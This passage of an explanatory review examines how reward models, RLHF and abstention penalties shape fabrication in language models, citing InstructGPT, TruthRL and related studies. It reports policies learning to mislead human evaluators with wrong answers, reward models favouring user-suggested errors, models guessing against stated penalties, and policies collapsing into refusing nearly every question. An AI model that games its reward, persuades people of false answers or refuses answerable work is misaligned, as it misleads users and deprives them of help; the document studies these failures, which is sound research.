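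Other biases could not be corrected. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the two Llama models preferred it 58% of the time, even though it chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user had suggested that one. Subtracting a direction for agreement didn't help, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other trade-offs. The reward favours a false claim because the user suggested it, so changing how the reward model treats hedging would not fix this bias.

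### How well reward models spot factual errors

A policy earns less reward for fabricating if the reward model recognises false claims. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests for this in its factuality category, one of six. In each case, the reward model has to score the accurate answer highest out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Papers on new reward models, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), still use the benchmark.

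The researchers collected some inaccurate answers that a model had produced on its own, and got others by instructing the model to include subtle factual errors. They used GPT-4o to classify all the answers as accurate or inaccurate.

Reward models found the natural errors harder to detect than the deliberate ones. This matters for training because the errors a policy makes are natural ones. A deliberate error may read a little oddly, whereas a natural fabrication is the answer the model rates most plausible. The final test set mixes 213 natural answers with 269 deliberately wrong ones, since using only natural errors would have left too few cases. Scores on it will therefore tend to overstate q, the share of fabrications that a reward model would recognise during training. Using GPT-4o for the labels could also inflate the estimate of q, because an invented detail that GPT-4o missed would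 be labelled accurate.

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested averaged 70.1% across most of what the benchmark covers, including mathematics and safety, so that figure isn't a detection rate for false claims. The top model on the leaderboard had the same preference for confident errors as the others, and removing most of that preference left average accuracy unchanged. A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score would therefore learn almost nothing about how it treats uncertainty.

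### What policies learn

There is some evidence that these biases reach the policy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that RLHF makes policies more likely to overstate their confidence, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers more assertive. A more assertive policy isn't necessarily less accurate, however, so the important question is whether its wrong answers also become more convincing.

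*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies policies trained to answer questions and write programs with an imperfect reward of the kind used in practice. The researchers had people evaluate the results and concluded that this reward taught the policy to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its output was wrong.

To check that the reward was to blame, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one. The policy earned a reward only if its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing because they didn't affect the reward, and many evaluators said they were unsure whether the answer was right. The perfect reward had fewer misleading side effects.

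Since both runs used reinforcement learning, the comparison suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method. Developers might miss this problem, because a team that judged its models by human approval would see little reason to switch to the reward that made them more accurate. Of these results, this one is the closest to fabrication, because it is about false answers that people accept as true. But the researchers could check every answer in both tasks, and developers can't do that for most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

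### The InstructGPT dispute

People have used the InstructGPT results, which include a direct count of made-up information, to argue both for and against RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported that on tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also gave a figure for the model trained only by imitation.

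| Model | Answers with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT (imitation only) | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (imitation, then RLHF) | 17.2% |

InstructGPT's rate is 21% in one publication and 17.2% in the other. Neither explains the difference, but the models rank the same with either figure. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 and more than twice as often as the SFT model. The full process clearly reduced fabrication, but all of the reduction came from the imitation stage (SFT), and RLHF then reversed part of it.

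One reader of Goldberg's essay cited this result against it. Another replied that the figure was misleading because it combines three model sizes, and that the SFT model was better only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only slightly.

The first part of the objection is correct. Ouyang and colleagues say they combined the sizes because they had too little data. But the rest is hard to reconcile with the combined rates. The overall gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT is 9.4 percentage points. If the SFT model had been better only at the largest size, that size would have to account for the whole gap. With equal numbers of answers from each size, the gap there would be at least 28 points, which is not a small margin. Even if nearly all the answers had come from the largest models, it would be more than 9 points. Different mixes of sizes in the two groups could change this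 calculation, but combining the sizes is not by itself a good reason to dismiss the result.

The same reader argued that failing to follow instructions is also a kind of hallucination, and that InstructGPT does better on that measure. This stretches the term too far. A summary that ignores a word limit may contain no false statements, and the researchers had raters mark failures to follow instructions separately from hallucinations.

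A better reason for caution is that the SFT model's low fabrication rate may have partly reflected how little it wrote. Raters marked each answer as a whole, so a longer answer had more chances to contain something invented. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model was producing very short or degenerate answers. They did not report fabrications per sentence, which would have shown whether answer length mattered. The instruction to put helpfulness first in the training data may also have contributed.

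The result also has less bearing on Schulman's and Goldberg's argument than either side assumed, because that argument was about questions answered from memory. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a given passage together made up only 8.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. InstructGPT's results show that RLHF can increase fabrication on these tasks, but not how it affects fabrication when a model answers from memory, such as when it writes a biography.

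### Evidence that preference training can improve truthfulness

For questions answered from memory, the InstructGPT paper uses a different test, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. Models trained on preferences did well on it. Ouyang and colleagues used models trained as graders to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative when the models saw the questions in a standard format with a few examples. "PPO only" is a version of InstructGPT trained without the extra next-word prediction during reinforcement learning.

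| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

Both preference-trained versions beat the SFT model at every size, and the gap is very large at the largest size. Part of that gap arises because the largest SFT model gave many answers that were true but uninformative. But InstructGPT also gave fewer false answers at that size, 28.8% compared with 48.5% for the SFT model. At the smallest size, it gave slightly more, 70.3% compared with 67.6%.

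A plausible explanation for the difference between the two tests is that raters notice some errors more easily than others. Many people know that a popular myth is false, so a rater can mark it down, and the reward model can learn to do the same. An invented detail in a summary is easy to miss unless the rater compares the summary with the original line by line. If this is right, preference training should reduce the false claims that raters recognise but do little about the ones they miss, or even encourage them. TruthfulQA would also be a poor measure of fabrication, because repeating a widespread myth is different from making up a court case.

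The improvement also didn't hold in another version of the test, in which Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Among the largest models, false answers then fell to 5.6% for the PPO-only version and 14.8% for the SFT model, but rose to 39.0% for InstructGPT. The PPO-only version and InstructGPT learnt from the same reward model, so the preference comparisons alone can't explain why only one followed the instruction to abstain. InstructGPT's extra training on next-word prediction may have been responsible, though the researchers don't discuss this result.

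Preference training doesn't always discourage hedging. InstructGPT often hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and the reward model had learnt to favour hedged answers even to easy questions. If they were right, comparisons don't inevitably produce the bias against uncertainty found in more recent reward models, and developers can shift that bias by changing what they ask of raters.

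More hedging would not necessarily reduce fabrication, however. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT first said that there was no clear answer. It then said that "some experts believe" that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and added further theories before saying that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The answer was cautious throughout, but the experts were invented. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this failure to a lack of training prompts with false premises, and suggested collecting more prompts designed to make the model fail.

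## Penalising a wrong answer more than "I don't know"

When a developer can check answers against known ones, they can choose the penalty for a wrong answer directly instead of relying on raters' comparisons. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ (lambda) is zero or more. Goldberg's 2023 proposal also had three reward levels.

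### How the penalty sets the threshold

With these three rewards, the formula for the answering threshold becomes

p* = λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. The table gives the average reward for answering, p − λ(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of being right. Abstaining always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
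| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, any guess that might be right has a positive expected reward. The lenient raters described earlier correspond to a λ of about 0.2 and the strict ones to about 5.4.

Rewarding abstentions has the same effect. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer also put the threshold at 75%, because subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

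A penalty limits wrong answers but does not rule them out. At λ = 9, even a policy with exact estimates of its chances of being right scores higher on average by giving an answer that has a 5% chance of being wrong than by saying "I don't know". The published summary of a talk by Vempala (2025), also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore claims too much, even in theory, when it presents negative scores for errors as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

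### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The best-known case for such penalties comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their argument starts with pretraining, before any reward is involved. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each a high probability. The researchers prove that

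error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model generates something false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and |V|/|E| is tiny for a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

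Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but common tests discourage abstaining. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention, which always gets zero. A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that knows just as much but abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers out of ten, but under the grading instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

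This complaint differs from Schulman's, which blamed reward models trained only on preferences. Even a perfect checker would encourage guessing if it gave abstentions and wrong answers the same score.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the way tests are scored affects how models are trained. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose between models by benchmark score, so a method that turns wrong guesses into abstentions appears to make a model worse. That is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini,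 which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

In the later version, the researchers also acknowledge a problem with the pretraining half of their argument. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists, so few should appear only once. By this reasoning, models should rarely invent references, but invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that neural networks may store such details badly.

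Both versions acknowledge that three categories are too few. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just as an entirely made-up one does, and the scheme has no category for an answer such as "I would guess 1954". A developer who trains on it has to decide whether to count that answer as wrong, as an abstention or as something in between.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself, for instance by telling the model that a mistake loses 3 points, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.) They argue that the right penalty depends on the use, and that a model can't adjust to a rule it isn't given.

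For the *Nature* version they tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. In the first comparison, they gave the models no scoring rule. The paper reports accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and subtracting that score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

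| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the version with the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the check, because the researchers replaced it there with one that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

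Stating a penalty also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

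*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found an even weaker response. It gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. At the highest penalty, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question. Reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

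The two experiments used different models and different questions. A model may detect a missing fact, such as an obscure vice-president's dates, more easily than a slip in its own calculation. Kalai and colleagues also described the rule as credit for abstaining, though a small test with penalties instead gave similar results. In both experiments the models guessed more often than the rule justified, which suggests that stating a penalty in the prompt can't replace training with one.

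### What happens to an abstention during training

In the main training experiment, *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a binary reward with a ternary one. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scheme above with λ = 1. They trained with GRPO, which scores each answer against others sampled for the same question.

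Suppose the policy writes only two answers to a question, an abstention and a fabrication. Under the binary reward both earn −1. The average is also −1, so neither has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from the pair. Under the ternary reward the abstention earns 0 and the fabrication −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes abstaining on such questions more likely.

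If the group also contains a correct answer, the binary reward gives the abstention the same negative advantage as a fabrication. It therefore never encourages abstaining and sometimes discourages it, while it rewards attempts that turn out to be correct. In the experiment, the binary reward quickly reduced abstentions to nearly zero.

Under the ternary reward, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below zero. With λ = 1, that happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of eight with one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +0.44 if two answers are right and five wrong, and −0.44 if five are right and two wrong. For any λ, the advantage is positive if the policy's accuracy on its attempts at that question is below λ / (1 + λ), so GRPO in effect estimates p from the group and compares it with this threshold. By Wei and colleagues'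 own formula, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as doing so.

GRPO also cancels the effect of the penalty's size in groups with no correct answer. An abstention and a fabrication get advantages of +1 and −1 whether λ is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A larger λ therefore affects training only on questions that the policy sometimes gets right.

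### Results with a ternary reward

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. They tested them on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, which mostly needs single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which need several facts combined. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if unsure, and a larger Llama model judged answers against reference answers. These are the averages over the four sets when the models answered from memory, as percentages of all questions:

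| Method | Llama, wrong | Llama, right | Qwen, wrong | Qwen, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 53.1 | 32.1 | 61.4 | 22.7 |
| RLHF | 57.8 | 20.7 | 62.5 | 21.8 |
| Binary reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 70.6 | 28.6 |
| Ternary reward | 20.5 | 31.0 | 12.9 | 18.6 |

Compared with prompting, the ternary reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by about one point. When Llama did answer, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%. The binary reward gave the highest accuracy of the four methods but also the most wrong answers, because the policy tried to answer nearly every question. The two rewards differ only in how they score abstentions, and the training method was otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

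The comparison with RLHF is much weaker evidence, and the 57.8% figure doesn't establish how preference training in general affects fabrication. Wei and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for this baseline and explain in an appendix how they built preference pairs for DPO, but they don't say what comparisons or reward model they used for RLHF. RLHF also didn't always increase wrong answers. On CRAG it reduced Llama's rate of wrong answers from 44.5% to 35.3%, and the higher average comes from the other three test sets. When the models could consult retrieved documents, RLHF lowered Llama's average rate from 54.1% to 49.6% and raised its accuracy.

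The DPO baseline is better documented. For questions that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, the researchers paired "I don't know" as the preferred answer with a random wrong answer. For other questions, they paired right answers with wrong ones. The pairs therefore included a preference for abstaining, which ordinary datasets may lack. With retrieved documents, Llama's average rate of wrong answers was 51.1% after DPO, compared with 18.8% for the ternary reward. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose again in the fourth. However, DPO learnt from a fixed set of pairs and GRPO from answers the policy was currently writing, so the difference may be due less to the reward than to when the answers were written.

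The averages hide large differences between test sets. Each cell below gives wrong answers first and right answers second, again without retrieval.

| Test set | Llama, prompted | Llama, ternary | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 44.5 / 40.1 | 16.3 / 38.7 | 48.1 / 30.6 | 8.7 / 24.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 49.2 / 43.9 | 30.9 / 43.8 | 60.1 / 27.7 | 25.0 / 23.5 |
| HotpotQA | 53.9 / 34.0 | 18.9 / 33.2 | 60.7 / 24.6 | 12.7 / 22.5 |
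| MuSiQue | 64.7 / 10.5 | 16.0 / 8.2 | 76.7 / 7.9 | 5.3 / 3.6 |

The effect carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. With λ = 1, a policy should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the trained Llama model answered questions on MuSiQue, it was wrong about twice as often as it was right, so it would have received more reward by abstaining every time.

Wei and colleagues also looked at CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. With retrieved documents, the ternary policy abstained on 84.5% of them and was wrong on the rest, while the binary policy was wrong on nearly all. On questions that offer a choice, such as which of two things is larger, the ternary policy was wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 39.8% for prompting. It abstained only about four points more often than prompting, so most of the improvement came from more right answers.

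### The cost in correct answers

Llama's accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the ternary reward than with the binary reward without retrieval, and 7.8 points lower with retrieval. Qwen's was about 10 points lower in both settings. Without retrieval, Llama gave about 7.5 fewer wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. With retrieval, it gave 3.7 fewer, because documents make more guesses correct.

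Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the use. Someone brainstorming titles for a quiz may prefer the guesses, but someone preparing a court filing would not. Wei and colleagues rank methods by accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers. This matches their training reward, so the ranking also subtracts 1 for each wrong answer.

This affects how to read their test of different rewards for abstaining. They trained Llama three times on CRAG with retrieval, keeping the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

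| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

The policies changed in the direction the thresholds predict. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward works best, which is true when a wrong answer loses 1 point. When it loses 3 points, the neutral policy scores 56.6 − 3 × 19.4 = −1.6 per 100 questions and the +0.5 policy scores +3.1. When it loses a third of a point, −0.5 is the matching reward, but the neutral policy scores slightly higher than the −0.5 one, so the match between penalty and result is only approximate.

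The researchers also tried adding to the ternary reward by giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This did not help, as wrong answers averaged 18.9% with the addition and 18.8% without it. They think the labels went out of date as the policy improved. The quality of the verifier had a much larger effect. With a simple rule-based verifier instead of a language model, the policy learned to abstain on almost everything, which the next section discusses.

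Larger models improved less, but without losing accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%. Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, averaged over the four sets, fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

The rates count every wrong answer, including misread documents, so some of the errors were ordinary mistakes rather than fabrications. All of these questions also have short answers that a verifier can compare with a reference answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained this way would leave a doubtful citation out of a long essay.

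### Raising the penalty further

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties, λ, for a wrong answer, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained with λ = 0 got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Those trained with λ between 1 and 5 got fewer than 2% wrong. They abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so they had learnt something about which puzzles they could solve.

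The policy trained with λ = 10 abstained far too often at first. After about 80 training steps it was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of hard ones. Anyone who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was too high. At λ = 20, the policy did settle into abstaining on everything.

On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

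| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by only one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers, but also about 25 points of right ones. This is close to what a penalty of 10 should produce, because the λ = 1 model would have got about 88% of the extra questions that the λ = 10 model declined right, just under the threshold of 91%.

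A single model that adjusts to any stated penalty would be more practical than a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying λ during training and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points between the separate models. This is a problem for the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, because even a model trained on stated penalties changed its behaviour only slightly in response to them.

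The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by putting each question to the most cautious model first and passing it to a less cautious one whenever the answer was "I don't know". On MATH this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 queries per question, but wrong answers rose again to 10.0%. Leaving out the λ = 0 model at the end of the chain gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

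Logic and mathematics are convenient for such experiments because a program can check every answer, but an error in a proof is usually a mistake rather than a fabrication. The same researchers found a similar pattern on medical exam questions, which depend more on memory, and on a medical test they hadn't used in training.

### When the model never abstains to begin with

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, also used medical questions and ran into a problem Goldberg had foreseen. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, giving +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. The medical questions had four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

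| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. In the lower rows, the two models responded very differently to the same rewards, so a developer can't assume that a value that worked for one model will work for another. The test set had only about 100 questions, and differences of less than 10 points may be due to chance.

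On open-ended mathematics, the same kind of training with a reward of −0.25 produced no abstentions from Granite. Before training, Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of problems, even when the prompt allowed "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen. In the TruthRL experiment, Llama abstained on about 15% of questions before training, which may be why it needed no preparation before reinforcement learning.

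Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model gave 35% right answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. They compare it with the untrained model, which got 54% wrong when the prompt allowed it to abstain, and report that wrong answers fell by half with a modest loss of accuracy. The fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning alone, which gave 66% right answers and 34% wrong. Adding the fine-tuning step reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31. Because the replacements were random, the examples could teach the model to say "I don't know" but gave it no information about when to say it.

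### Released models

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for released models on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

According to the commentary site Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the test in April 2026 and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to a little under 39% of all questions.

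The rate can also rise as a model learns more. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but one gets 50 right and the other 75, and both abstain on the rest. Their rates are 40% and 80%, although the second model is better by any ordinary standard. Even so, a rate of nearly nine in ten means GPT-5.5 seldom abstained when it lacked the right answer. Training with a binary reward could have this effect, but so could example answers that never abstain, or a reward model that favours confident guesses. The rate alone can't show which was responsible.

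Developers' public statements do little to settle the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Any penalty λ above zero would fit that ranking, and λ = 0.1 would still favour answering over abstaining at a 10% chance of being right. Mohamadi and colleagues note that developers train frontier reasoning models with reinforcement learning but have not documented the reward functions.

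## When penalties lead to refusing everything, and rewarding stated confidence instead

When a wrong answer loses λ points, the best policy answers whenever its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). Training may not reach this policy, because it changes the model's weights in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction in which average reward rises fastest at that point. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that under certain conditions these steps lead to a policy that refuses almost every question, including ones it could answer well.

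### How a policy stops answering

Let a be the probability that the policy answers a question instead of abstaining. The network computes a number v for each question, and a = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the policy is right with probability p when it answers, answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is a · m. The push on v during training, including the KL penalty, is then

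a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting model's value. Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

The reward's influence predictably fades, because a policy that almost never answers learns almost nothing about what answering would earn. Che and colleagues' new point is that the KL penalty's influence fades too, so the penalty stops working just when developers need it.

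The KL penalty is also too small to rule out total refusal. If the starting model abstains on 10% of questions, refusing everything gives a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.3. With β = 0.01, the penalty subtracts only 0.023 points per question, while a wrong answer loses λ points.

On a single question, the fading would only slow training, because the expression in brackets still has the right sign. The problem arises when the policy trains on many questions at once. Suppose λ = 4.5, so the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. That chance is 25% on four-fifths of the questions and 90% on the rest. Answering a hard question scores −3.13 on average, and answering an easy one scores +0.45. A policy that answers everything averages −2.41, one that refuses everything scores 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, averages 0.09.

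Almost all the available improvement comes from refusing. If the same weights determine v for every question, the strong push against answering hard questions also lowers v for easy ones. By the time the policy stops answering hard questions, it rarely answers easy ones either, so the small reward for answering them has almost no effect.

The average reward rises towards zero as the policy stops answering. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward curve will see steady improvement.

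The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the kind of model that Che and colleagues analyse:

- Answering every question would score below zero on average. In other words, the average chance of being right is below λ / (1 + λ).
- The decision to answer depends on weights shared between questions and on a signal with a limited range, such as a confidence between 0 and 1.
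- Abstaining is an action that the policy can choose during training.

The policy can recover, because it slowly learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, but the limited range of the signal can delay recovery far beyond a normal training run. Some common remedies don't help. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, fades as the KL penalty does. Discarding groups in which every sample abstained makes each training step more effective but requires correspondingly more samples. Reversing the KL penalty, to KL(π_ref ‖ π), would stop the answer rate from falling to zero, but RLHF does not normally use that version.

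Difficult factual questions can easily meet the first condition. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark Artificial Analysis launched in 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. At launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, and the others got at least as many questions wrong as right. Later models do better, and GPT-5.5 would score well above zero.

A poor verifier can also create this condition, which probably explains why Wei and colleagues' policy abstained on almost everything when they used a rule-based verifier. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, but the verifier accepts only two-thirds of its correct answers because the rest use different wording. The policy's measured accuracy is then 40%, below the 50% threshold for λ = 1. Che and colleagues found the same kind of error when they manually checked their automatic grading. Counting the correct answers that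 the program had missed raised accuracy on their hard questions from 23% to between 30% and 35%.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

Che and colleagues' second result concerns GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose seven of a group's eight samples abstain and one answers. With λ = 4.5, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong answer −2.65. These numbers would be the same for λ = 1 or λ = 9, because the only nonzero reward in the group also determines the standard deviation.

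When answers are this rare, the policy learns to answer more often if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold is 50% for every λ. With λ = 4.5, training encourages answers that have a 50% to 82% chance of being right, even though the penalty should discourage them. At 70%, for example, the average reward for answering is −0.65.

Once several samples in each group answer, the size of the penalty matters again, and the penalty pushes the answer rate back down. On these questions, the policy settles on the order of one answer per group. Doubling the group size could change the guessing rate more than doubling the penalty would.

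The researchers checked this by training only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model. As predicted, changing λ between 1, 4 and 9 did not change the direction or strength of training when answers were rare.

### The collapse in language models

To test the collapse, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of two Qwen 2.5 models on trivia questions. They used a method without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so these runs test the fading push, not the erased penalty. Four-fifths of the questions were ones the model got right 15–35% of the time, and it got the rest right at least 90% of the time. Each output had to start with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could directly read the probability of answering.

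The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times and tested it on 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 100% to below 1%, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

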